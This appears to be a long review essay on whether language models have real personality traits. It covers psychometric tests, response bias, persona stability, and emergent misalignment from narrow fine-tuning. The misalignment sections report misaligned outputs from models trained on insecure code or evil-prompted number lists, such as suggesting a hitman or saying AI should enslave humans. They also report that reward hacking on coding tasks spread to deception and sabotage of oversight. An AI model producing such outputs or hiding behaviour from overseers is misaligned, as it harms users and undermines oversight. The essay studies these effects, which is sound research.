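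The researchers needed many respondents per model to calculate correlations, so they made 1,250 versions of the prompt. Each version included one of 50 short biographies, such as one of someone who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli, and the instructions also varied. They then checked reliability, which is whether statements about the same trait drew consistent ratings. They also checked validity, which here meant that the two questionnaires agreed on each trait, kept different traits apart, and gave scores that correlated with 11 related tests as they do in people. The evidence for both was stronger in larger models and in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, reports the same pattern.

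This supports the idea that size matters, but the ability that improved was answering consistently on behalf of a given biography. The researchers supplied the differences between respondents. A system with good word associations could link an animal shelter to kindness, and kindness to "I value cooperation". Word statistics already contain much of the structure of human traits.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found an even shallower way to get a stable profile. They treated each of 56 chat models as one respondent and looked for response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the statement. Questionnaires can detect it because they mix forward statements, such as "I worry about things", with reverse ones, such as "I keep my cool". If *F* and *R* are a respondent's average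 ratings on the two kinds and *m* is the midpoint of the scale, then

trait = m + (F − R)/2
bias = (F + R)/2 − m

A model that rates both kinds at 4 on a five-point scale gets a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. Across many respondents, *F* and *R* correlate negatively if differences in the trait dominate and positively if differences in bias do. If their correlation is ρ, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variation. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, so bias accounts for 9% of this variation in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models.

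Five of the models gave the same rating to every statement. An n-gram model that uses only the last three words could do that, because if every prompt ends with "My rating is", its most probable rating is always the same. On a questionnaire with only forward statements, a constant high rating would look like a strong trait. Meyer and colleagues found the same effect across their whole panel. On questionnaires and tasks where nearly all the items pointed the same way, a standard measure of reliability reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. Where half the items were reversed, the consistency fell to about zero.

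However, these percentages describe differences between models. If every assistant had the same calm, friendly character, there would be no trait differences between them, and bias would explain nearly all the remaining variation. That probably isn't the full explanation, because the models' trait scores clustered near the midpoint, and a calm, friendly character should score well away from it. But half the open models had at most about 7.5 billion weights. Across the instruments that allowed the comparison, average bias was 0.23 for the ten proprietary models, 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. Among the open models, bias fell only slightly with size, and the decline was not statistically significant for any trait.

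The two studies are compatible because one compares biographies within a model and the other compares models. Meyer and colleagues measured the Big Five with Serapio-García and colleagues' longer questionnaire, in which nearly half the statements are reversed. A model that agreed with every statement would not have appeared reliable, so the more reliable models must have responded to the statements' content. Links between opposites such as "worry" and "cool" might still be enough to produce those responses.

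### Asking again in other words

Models do well on tests that only repeat the same question. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a study from November 2026 in which psychologists asked seven models to describe themselves in German, ten times each. The answers were fairly stable, and the models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. This stability doesn't rule out shallow association, because the weights don't change between sessions and a table of word counts would also give similar answers to a repeated question.

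Tosato, Helbling and colleagues ran a harder test on 29 models in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. Two were Claude models of unknown size, and the rest had between 1 billion and 671 billion weights. They put the questions in 250 random orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. In most of the experiments they set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picked its most probable token and any variation came from the prompt.

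Larger models gave steadier answers, but those with over 400 billion weights still had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. The study cannot show whether this is a lot compared with people, because its human figures are published norms for differences between people, not results from the same people answering in 250 orders. Tosato and colleagues' suggestion that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour therefore goes further than their data. They also warn that larger models give more extreme ratings, which leaves less room for variation and may make them look steadier than they are.

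Some of the other results don't fit well with the view that a character governs the answers. In the four models in this comparison with at least 50 billion weights, paraphrasing caused more variation than reordering did, although a stable trait should survive a change of wording. Writing out reasoning first also made the ratings vary more from run to run, while making each rating more confident in many of the models. Tosato and colleagues think the models produced different justifications in different runs and then answered accordingly. Questions that make no sense for a machine don't explain the variation, because the answers varied about as much when the team replaced "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects" and changed other items in the same way.

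Reordering questions tests something different from paraphrasing them. Order can affect the answers only if earlier questions and answers are still in the context, so an n-gram model with a window shorter than one question would pass perfectly. Passing is therefore evidence of a steady character only in a system that could have failed. The same condition applies to Ward and colleagues' test of whether a trait persists through a conversation.

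Translating a question changes nearly every word in it. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found stable, model-specific patterns in questionnaire answers, but models were harder to recognise from their answers across languages than within one language. The patterns that do carry over might reflect a trait, but they might also reflect response bias, because a model that tends to choose 4 on a rating scale can do so in any language.

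*PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models' profiles were reproducible under neutral conditions but shifted when the prompt described a particular place or event. Mischel and Shoda found that children's behaviour also varied with the situation in a stable way, so such shifts are not by themselves evidence against character. To show that a model has a similar "if … then" profile, researchers would have to describe the same situation in several wordings and get the same shift each time.

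### Self-description and conduct

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models behave in line with the traits they claim to have. The researchers used six base models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, their chat versions, and six large chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. The researchers ran each item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

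The chat versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models did, and their answers varied about 40% less. The correlations between their trait scores were also closer to those found in people. So post-training produced much of the apparent personality, as Marks and colleagues' theory of persona selection would predict. But learned associations would also become steadier after training on many polite, confident replies.

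Han and colleagues then gave the 12 chat models five tasks adapted from psychology. To measure risk-taking, they asked how many of 32 face-down cards the model would turn over. Good cards earned points, while a bad card deducted points and ended the game. To measure stereotyping, they had the model assign words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups. For the two honesty tasks, they asked the model factual questions and compared its confidence in its answers with its accuracy, and with its confidence when they asked again. To measure sycophancy, they had the model answer a moral dilemma with yes or no, then answer again after the user argued for the opposite.

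Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction expected from studies of people, while chance would give 50%. Across all links, significant or not, the smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction 43–50% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3, with 235 billion weights, 82%. Only Qwen3 was clearly better than chance. This hints that size matters, but Qwen3 also belongs to a later generation than the other Qwen models in the study and may differ from them in many other ways.

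Finally, Han and colleagues prompted the models to adopt an agreeable or a self-regulated persona, then tested how well a model's scores predicted whether the persona was present. In the result they highlight, each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the agreeable persona was present by about 52. Each additional standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied those odds by 1.03, which is practically no effect. The self-regulated persona likewise raised self-reported self-regulation but did not reliably change how many cards the models turned.

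A model relying on shallow association would behave this way. A prompt full of words like "kind" and "cooperative" has close verbal links to a statement about being considerate, but none to the number of cards one should turn over. The result is therefore evidence against a persona that governs both words and actions, at least for these prompts and models. Serapio-García and colleagues had earlier found that prompting a model to have a certain personality changed the social media posts it wrote, but this is limited evidence for such a persona because the adjectives in the prompt can directly influence the words in a post.

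Two problems limit what the mismatch shows. Part of the analysis compares runs of the same model, which differ only in the prompt, the temperature and chance. If the model's agreeableness is the same in every run, it cannot predict differences in behaviour, even if the trait is real. The card game is also a doubtful measure of temperament, since it has a right answer. If one of the 32 cards loses 250 points and the others earn 10 each, turning another card is worthwhile only while more than 25 good ones remain, so the best number to turn is six (a seventh would break even on average). A bold model and a timid one would both answer six if they could do the calculation.

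It is also uncertain how sycophancy in models compares with agreeableness in people. An agreeable person may give in over where to have dinner but not over whether to sacrifice one life for five. In a better test, an agreeable persona might be asked for tedious favours or given a chance to forgive an insult, using no words from the prompt that set up the persona.

### Letting a model choose

In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) tested models' traits without asking the models to describe themselves. They gave a model two traits, such as "poetic" and "structured", and told it to adopt one for the conversation without saying which. A second model read the reply and judged which trait it showed. They repeated this more than 10,000 times for each of nine models from different developers, using pairs from a list of 144 traits.

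Krishna and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players, in which a trait gains points by beating another and gains more for beating a strong one. On the usual scale, a trait with rating *A* should beat one with rating *B* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

GPT-5.1's creative traits had an average rating of 757, where 1000 is neutral. A trait at 757 should win about 20% of its contests with a neutral one.

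The nine models ranked the traits similarly, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 and averaging 0.76. "Systematic", "methodical" and "analytical" ranked near the top, and every model had "foolish" and "sycophantic" among its bottom 15 traits. The models differed most on traits in the middle of the rankings, such as "poetic" and "playful". Some of the agreement may come from the judge, because a judge that readily labels any tidy reply "structured" would raise that trait's rank for all nine models.

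From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th, while "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. Krishna and colleagues think it highly likely that the two share a base model. If so, the changes came from later training. Such traits may not be emergent, since OpenAI could have trained for some of them directly.

Preferences are coherent if they fit on one scale, so that a model that chooses "patient" over "playful" and "playful" over "foolish" also chooses "patient" over "foolish". Shallow association can produce this coherence, so coherence alone does not show that a model has real preferences. If each trait word has a fixed strength of association with the way assistants write, and the model always chooses the word with the stronger association, its choices will rank all 144 traits consistently. Even if larger models had more coherent preferences, that alone would not show that they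 had a character. Krishna and colleagues cannot say whether larger models are more coherent, because they tested only one model from each developer, in most cases a smaller version.

Presenting the choice differently would be more informative. Researchers could describe the traits without naming them, or offer situations in which a patient reply and an impatient one are equally well organised. If the ranking stayed the same, it would depend less on the trait words.

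### Long conversations

In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues used questionnaires to test whether chatbots' answers changed during conversations. Pairs of chatbots discussed 36 personal questions that psychologists had originally used with people, on topics such as friendship, regret and one's relationship with one's mother. The researchers ran 20 conversations for each of nine models, without giving them a persona.

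The paper concludes that larger models drift more. This contradicts the prediction that larger models have firmer characters, but the evidence is uneven. On 12 personality scales, Llama 3.1 stayed stable on four with 8 billion weights, four with 70 billion and only one with 405 billion. Qwen 2 stayed stable on 11 at both of its sizes, and Mixtral on seven at both. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were stable on none, but OpenAI has not published their sizes. Within a model family, the number of stable scales fell only between the two larger Llama models.

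The topics the models talked about suggest an explanation. The small models often mentioned being digital or assisting users, while the large ones talked about embarrassing memories and their mothers, as if they had lived human lives. A model that has just invented a difficult childhood might well answer a questionnaire as a person with that childhood would, as a good predictor should. In that case, drift away from the assistant's usual answers would show that the model keeps track of a character, but not that it has a lasting character of its own. Self-mimicry could also produce drift, without the model representing a speaker.

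Tosato and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Keeping the earlier conversation in the context made their larger models steadier and their smaller ones less steady. But their conversations consisted of questions from the same questionnaire. A model that uses its context well will keep its ratings consistent with its earlier ones, and will also change them after a long talk about an imaginary family. Both results could reflect larger models' better use of earlier text, and neither shows whether that use involves a character.

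Assigning a persona did not reliably make the model more stable. Choi and colleagues found that the 405-billion-weight Llama was stable on only one of the 12 scales without a persona. Outgoing, goal-oriented personas raised that to six, but emotionally sensitive ones left it at one.

A model's behaviour can also change over time while its self-description stays the same. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models' reports about themselves hardly changed between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation, but observers saw strongly marked personas fade, a change that self-report questionnaires alone would miss. A program that looked up the persona's description in the prompt whenever it was given a questionnaire would show the same pattern, because its answers would still match the persona while its ordinary conversation returned to its usual style.

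Models don't always drift back to their default, however. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gave models the personas of patients. Their scores on a symptom questionnaire were very similar across separate conversations, and 30% of the combinations of question and condition produced the same score in all 50 runs. But over nine exchanges on neutral subjects, the scores of four of the five models rose, indicating worse symptoms. Copying the tone of neutral exchanges is unlikely to have caused this, although the models could still have built on their own earlier answers about symptoms.

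### The missing baseline

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent and fairly stable profiles, but notes that they may only reflect common patterns in language. Researchers could test this by giving the same questions and tasks to a predictor known to be shallow. Meyer, Han and Tosato and their colleagues compared language models with one another and with people, but not with anything simpler.

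An n-gram model would be an easy baseline to include. Han and colleagues' prompt for base models ends with "My rating is", so a model that sees only the previous three words would give every statement the same rating. Its self-description would seem very stable but would predict nothing about its conduct. A program based on word vectors, which place words that appear in similar contexts close together, would be harder to beat. It could rate each statement by how near its words are to the adjectives in a persona prompt. It would probably reproduce much of the effect of Han and colleagues' personas on self-description, although it might misrate reversed statements, because opposites such as "calm" and "anxious" often appear in similar contexts.

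In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, researchers gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had them predict how those people would respond to nine other questionnaires. The pattern of correlations in the models' answers closely matched the pattern in the human data, with an R² above 0.89, and the match was substantially better than for predictions based on similarity of meaning. So the models had learned more about how human traits go together than that measure of similarity captures. But they were playing the parts of particular people, so the result doesn't bear on how a model behaves without an assigned role.

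Claims about model size also need controlled tests, using models from one family that differ in size and as little else as possible. Tosato and colleagues tested several sizes of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, but few of the models were very large, and developers may post-train different sizes differently. The Pythia models that Belrose and colleagues studied would avoid the post-training problem, because they are base models and researchers could give each the same post-training. However, even the largest Pythia model may be too small. With a wider range of sizes, researchers could test whether models' behaviour matches their self-descriptions more closely at each larger size, using tasks that share no wording with the questionnaire. If it did, and the n-gram and word-vector baselines stayed at chance on the same tasks, links between surface wordings would be a poor explanation.

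## Tests by training: whether narrow lessons change the whole character

Fine-tuning can show how changing one behaviour affects a model's other behaviours, whereas comparing models of different sizes can only show which behaviours go together. Researchers teach a model one behaviour and then look for changes in behaviour they did not teach. If learning is shallow, the model should apply what it learned only as far as new situations resemble the training examples. If training changes a represented character, the model should also start doing other things such a character would do.

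A toy program makes this exact. Suppose that it lists the features of each prompt and each reply, and links every prompt feature to every reply feature with some weight. Its score for a reply is the sum of the weights between the features present. When it sees a training example, it strengthens each link in the example by η(1 − p), where η is a small constant and p is the probability it already gave to that reply, so it learns little from replies it expected. The score of any other reply to any other prompt then rises by

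η(1 − p) × m × n,

where m is the number of features that the two prompts share and n is the number that the two replies share.

Training a network to write bad code also changes its advice about marriage if one of its features is "something a malicious person would write". If its features are only words and formatting, the advice stays the same, because the two kinds of reply share no features. The learning rule is the same in both cases, so these experiments test which features a network has.

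### Insecure code

The best-known result of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave harmfully more broadly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and their 2026 paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, summarises that discovery and adds new experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each followed by code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for, and no comment. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans when someone asked for its philosophical thoughts.

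On a set of eight such questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for agreement with human values, and those below 30 out of 100 counted as misaligned. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

*Nature* published the paper with a *Peer Review File*, which contains the anonymous referees' reports and the replies to them. In it, Betley and colleagues quote rates that Chua and colleagues obtained with other training material:

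| Training material | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Harmful legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Harmful security advice | 51% | 14% |
| Insecure code | 48% | not given |

GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers equally often after training on bad medical advice and after training on insecure code. Surface similarity can't easily explain this, because bad medical advice looks much more like bad advice about a husband than insecure code does. But when OpenAI researchers mixed bad examples with good ones, insecure code caused broad misalignment only when at least 75% of the examples were bad, while 25% was enough for medical advice. Bad medical advice may cause broad misalignment more easily because it resembles the test questions. It may also be better evidence of ill will, since well-meaning programmers often write insecure code.

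Model size also matters. After training on insecure code, misalignment was very low in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1. Turner and colleagues trained models on bad advice and found that the rate rose with size in the Qwen and Llama families, though not in Gemma. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues argue that inferring the malicious intention behind a set of examples takes fairly advanced reasoning, which they would not expect from weak models. But larger models also have richer associations, so the trend alone doesn't show that they infer an intention.

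The rate of misaligned answers varies a great deal between questions. It was lower on a further 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. A referee noted that the rate there was about 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues replied with results from GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to these questions much more often than GPT-4o did.

Only 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, which a simple theory of inferred character does not easily explain. Suppose that a malicious programmer puts a flaw in 80% of replies and an honest one makes such a mistake in 10%. Each flawed reply then multiplies the odds of malice by eight. If the odds started at 1,000 to 1 against malice, four flawed replies would make it more likely than not, and 6,000 would make it practically certain. A malicious person might still behave well most of the time, or training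 might only partly shift the balance among many characters. Betley and colleagues suggest that several personas become active for each request and that sampling determines which one answers, but they call this an intuition rather than a rigorous explanation.

One referee also points out that the effect did not appear when the insecure code was in the prompt instead of the training data. A prompt has room for fewer examples, but an ideal predictor would need only a few, so fine-tuning GPT-4o is not the same as giving such a predictor more evidence.

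### The same code on request

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same code after rewriting the users' messages to request security flaws for purposes such as teaching. As the theory of persona selection predicts, these models did not become broadly misaligned. Researchers now use the same idea in a safety measure called inoculation prompting, rewording training prompts so that an otherwise unwanted reply becomes acceptable.

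Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's perceived intention matters as well as the content of its replies. A referee objected that the models might be responding to benign words in the prompt, such as a mention of a class. Betley and colleagues replied that bad advice in many other subjects also causes misalignment, and that subtle errors cause slightly more of it than obvious ones. This is good evidence that the misalignment doesn't come from sinister wording, but it doesn't rule out that benign wording prevents misalignment when users request the code.

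The toy program suggests another explanation. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code unasked, so p was small and it could learn a lot from each example. A model that readily writes such code on request has a p close to 1, so further examples hardly change it. At p = 0.95, the program learns a nineteenth as much from each example as it does at p = 0.05. The request might therefore prevent misalignment because it leaves the model with little to learn.

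Two further versions of the experiment would separate these explanations. In one, a user asks for safe code for a security class and gets insecure code anyway. In the other, researchers start with a model that refuses to write insecure code even for a class, and train it to comply. The explanations predict the following:

| Training examples | Benign words prevent harm | Little to learn | An inferred character |
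|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, unrequested | Misalignment spreads | Misalignment spreads | Misalignment spreads |
| Insecure code on request, from a willing model | Little spread | Little spread | Little spread |
| Insecure code for a class that asked for safe code | Little spread | Misalignment spreads | Misalignment spreads |
| Insecure code on request, from a model that used to refuse | Little spread | Misalignment spreads | Little spread |

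The first two rows describe the experiments that Betley and colleagues ran, and all three explanations fit them.

### Other deflationary explanations

Betley and colleagues filtered the code so that words like "exploit" and "kill" would not draw out violent answers. Neither word appears in it, and "payload" occurs five times in 6,000 examples, always in an ordinary function call. Models trained on the same code, given in response to requests for it, saw the same vocabulary and did not become misaligned.

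Fine-tuning may instead merely undo a model's safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) presents the effect as an erosion of safety alignment, and one of *Nature*'s referees thought earlier research had largely explained it. That research had found a single direction in models' activations that controls whether they refuse harmful requests, so narrow fine-tuning might weaken refusal everywhere.

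Betley and colleagues reply that refusing a harmful request is different from volunteering harm. Models they trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment. The models trained on insecure code usually kept refusing openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent ones. OpenAI researchers also found emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

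Betley and colleagues also tested a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has had no post-training. After training on either secure or insecure code, it answered every question with code. This is a clear case of shallow learning, because the format spread to prompts unrelated to programming. To test the model's character anyway, the researchers placed each question inside a small web program for it to complete. The version trained on insecure code gave far more misaligned answers than the version trained on secure code. In one completion, for example, it told a bored user to go and hurt themselves.

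The exact rates are uncertain because some answers, such as a script that displays the message "join my cult", count both as insecure code and as misalignment. But the effect also occurs without safety training, so safety training can't be its source.

The strongest evidence for surface links is the effect of format. Misalignment became more common when Betley and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer in Python code or JSON, a data format that looks like code. With the Python format, misalignment appeared even in models that had shown none on the ordinary questions.

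In another experiment, the researchers had a model continue 14,927 lists of numbers under a system prompt to be "evil and misaligned", then trained GPT-4o on the lists without that prompt. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model's answers were most misaligned when questions closely matched the training format, starting with a list of numbers and asking for an answer of a few words separated by commas. Training on lists that a model had produced with no system prompt, or with a benign one, caused almost no misalignment.

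Links between words could explain the result with numbers, because 666 and 911 often occur in writing about evil or violence. Format alone can't explain the result with code. In the toy program, a familiar format raises m, but the lesson spreads only if the replies also share a feature, and advice to hire a hitman has no wording in common with a flawed program. The two may still be linked indirectly, if people who discuss breaking into computers also tend to write violent things. Or the model may have a hostile character that it shows mainly in a familiar setting, as the children at Mischel and Shoda's summer camp were aggressive in some situations and not in others.

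A referee asked whether the effect depends on a high sampling temperature. Betley and colleagues repeated the test at lower temperatures and found misalignment at all of them, with no clear pattern.

### Old names for birds

The character a model picks up from narrow training need not be malicious. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained to answer with archaic bird names then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889. A modern sentence about the number of states shares little wording with an archaic bird name, so direct surface similarity can't explain the answer.

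*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that the user always wrote "Name a bird species" in the original training examples. The old names came from the naturalist John James Audubon, whose book on American birds appeared between 1827 and 1838. The change towards a nineteenth-century persona was broad in GPT-4.1, much weaker in a model with public weights and not significant in Qwen3-8B. This fits the idea that larger models infer more about who is writing, although the three models differ in more than size.

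There were 26 states when Audubon finished the book, so the model seems to have picked up the nineteenth century in general rather than the date of its source. Its answer could come from inferring a speaker from that century or from a loose cluster of associations with old books. Even a clear inference here would only show that models can infer something lasting about a speaker, not that they can infer temperament.

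*Homeopathic Learning* also mixes the old names with several kinds of clean data, including names from Audubon that are still in use and modern names for the same birds. Training a separate model on each list would help locate the cause. If Audubon's surviving names had the same effect as the archaic ones, the cause would probably be their association with the book. If only the archaic names had that effect, their age would matter more.

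### Wicked advice and wrong advice

Su and colleagues compared training on a character with training on incorrect advice. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one, or a "hallucinating" one that confidently made things up. They then fine-tuned two chat models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, on these answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on incorrect advice with no assigned character.

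The evil answers made the models far more malicious on unrelated questions, while the incorrect advice left misalignment near zero. All three characters carried over from one subject to another, though evil carried over less strongly than the other two. Su and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment comes mainly from learning a character rather than from learning errors.

This doesn't follow, because they asked for "overt malice" in the evil answers, so the training replies and the malicious test replies shared a tone and probably much of their vocabulary. In the toy program, n would be large for the evil lesson and small for the incorrect advice, so shallow learning predicts the same difference. A fairer comparison would use replies in the same neutral tone that differ only in whether the adviser means to do harm.

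The near-zero result for wrong advice also conflicts with other work. According to the *Peer Review File*, Turner and colleagues tested models of the same types and sizes and found emergent misalignment in all of them after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Su and colleagues used different advice and counted only clear malice or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts as misalignment, which may explain some of the difference.

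Training on incorrect advice lowered the models' scores on a broad test of school and university subjects, while training on evil answers hardly changed them. Su and colleagues interpret the drop as a loss of ability. But a careless or badly informed person would give bad advice about cars and also get history wrong, and the models trained on incorrect advice might have learned that character instead of an evil one. If so, prompting them to answer as an expert should restore their scores, which it couldn't do if they had lost the knowledge.

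### The style of a corpus

A supporter of the shallow account would expect a training text's style to shape a model's personality scores even if the model infers no author. *Experiences Build Characters* (Wang, Zhuang and Liu, 2026) reports a link between style and scores. The researchers used continued pretraining (more next-token prediction on chosen text) to make 11 versions of the base model Llama-3-8B, each trained on a different kind of text, such as court opinions, classic literature, or programming forums and code. They measured features of each corpus, such as its variety of words and its share of commands, and gave each model a Big Five questionnaire of about a thousand items.

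The scores are a weak basis for any theory. They all lie between 2.75 and 3.46 on a five-point scale, and the answers to individual items have standard deviations between 1.07 and 1.58. Choosing every rating at random would give an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41.

If there are about 200 items per trait and the answers are independent, chance alone would spread 11 average scores over about 0.29 points. Chance could therefore explain the extraversion scores, which span only 0.25 points. The openness and conscientiousness scores each span about 0.5, so some of these differences are probably real. However, the model trained on medical papers and Wikipedia had the highest score, or tied for the highest, on four of the five traits, including both conscientiousness and neuroticism. That may partly reflect the tendency to choose high ratings that Meyer and colleagues found in other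 models.

Wang and colleagues state in their introduction that frequent commands in the training text increase extraversion, but the correlation in their data is weakly negative, at about −0.32 across the 11 models. The model trained on the mathematical corpus, which had by far the most commands, scored 2.99 for extraversion, compared with 3.33 for the original Llama. They call this paradoxical and attribute that model's relatively high agreeableness to the "we" of mathematical writing. With 11 models, five traits and five features of style, a few such patterns are bound to appear by chance.

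Even a strong correlation wouldn't favour the shallow account, because the corpora also had different authors. Lawyers write longer sentences than people on programming forums, and may have different temperaments. To separate style from author, researchers could rewrite one corpus in several styles without changing what its authors do or decide.

### Removing the shared cues

Reinforcement learning removes one source of surface cues, because the model doesn't copy replies that someone else wrote. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that discovered such tricks while learning to code later misbehaved on unrelated tests. The post describes an attempt to reproduce this result with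 public models, because outsiders don't have Claude's weights or training details.

Some shared cues remain, because in one version of the experiment the models first trained on artificial documents whose text could have linked cheating to other misconduct. OpenAI researchers found a narrower effect when they rewarded cheating on real coding tasks: deception and sabotage of oversight increased, but the models did not become broadly misaligned. A person who cheats at work may lie about it without wanting to harm anyone, so a narrower spread is compatible with the model representing a character.

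To test whether a model learns character or only tone, researchers could train one copy on replies that are rude but generous and another on replies that are courteous but mean. They would then ask each copy to make decisions about loans, favours and insults by choosing among numbered, equally polite options. The questions would be in a different language and format from the training examples. If the model had learned only tone, the copies would have no basis for choosing, or the rude copy would choose the unkind options. If it had learned character, the rude copy would choose the generous options and the courteous copy would choose the mean ones.

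Indirect links between kinds of generous behaviour could still produce the second result. To limit these links, researchers could use the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and pick behaviours that the data seldom connects, even through other words. They could also train a program based on word vectors on the same lessons and see how much of the result it reproduces.

Researchers would then need to repeat the experiment across the sizes of one model family. Larger models may learn more from the same examples, so each should be trained until it performs the original lesson equally well, rather than for a fixed number of steps. Researchers could also track how far a habit of format spreads, as when the base Qwen model answered everything in code. If the spread of generosity grew with size while the spread of format did not, stronger learning in general would not easily explain the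 growth. If generosity stopped spreading at every size once the shared cues were removed, surface links would become the better explanation of emergent misalignment too.

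## Tests inside the model: whether internal trait representations control behaviour

According to the theory of persona selection, training on bad advice turns a model into a more malicious character. If so, the training should change some state inside the network, and reversing that one change should undo many kinds of harmful behaviour. Since 2025, several teams have looked for such states by comparing a model's activations when it shows a trait with those when it doesn't.

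### Making a persona vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents a method that needs only the name of a trait and a description of it. For the trait "evil", it works roughly like this:

1. A program writes instructions that tell the model to be evil, and opposing instructions that tell it not to be.
2. The model answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep those that clearly show the intended side.
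4. At one layer of the network, they average the activations over the evil answers and over the harmless ones, then subtract the second average from the first.

The result is a persona vector, a list of thousands of numbers that gives the direction from harmless to evil. Both sets of answers are to the same questions, so most of the effect of topic cancels out. Anything else that regularly distinguishes the evil answers remains in the vector, including a melodramatic tone or frequent use of certain words.

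Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method, with 20 questions and five versions of the instructions for each trait. To steer a model, they add the vector *v* to its activations *h* as it writes:

h ← h + c · μ · v/|v|

Here v/|v| is the vector scaled to a length of 1, μ is the usual length of the model's activations at that layer, and *c* is the strength. With *c* = 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as a typical activation.

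Anthropic tried the method on two chat models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. It focused on evil, sycophancy and making things up, but also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user. The vectors were also active before an answer began, and more strongly when the answer went on to show the trait. But the researchers produced these differences with system prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait, so the vectors may only have reflected the wording of the prompt.

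The results from training are harder to explain that way. Models trained on examples whose only fault was wrong answers to maths problems became more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up. Subtracting the vectors afterwards reversed such changes but made the models less capable. Adding the vectors *during* training worked better, because it limited the bad traits with little or no loss of ability. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. The vector already shifts the model's personality towards one that fits the examples, so training doesn't have to change the weights as much.

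A simpler explanation is that adding the vector makes the bad examples less surprising, so there is less to learn from them. The same explanation applies to insecure code written on request. But an evil vector could make a wrong sum less surprising only if the network connects evil with wrong sums, even though the two share no wording.

Anthropic also used the vectors to pick training examples from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the examples that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector became the most sycophantic. This held even after another model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some requests for romantic role-play, for instance, activated the vector.

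### The toxic persona

To build a persona vector, a researcher must first name a trait. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, instead searched GPT-4o for whatever narrow training had changed. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a set of 2.1 million.

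The team compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak and on prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by giving it a persona. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, this activity rose noticeably even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

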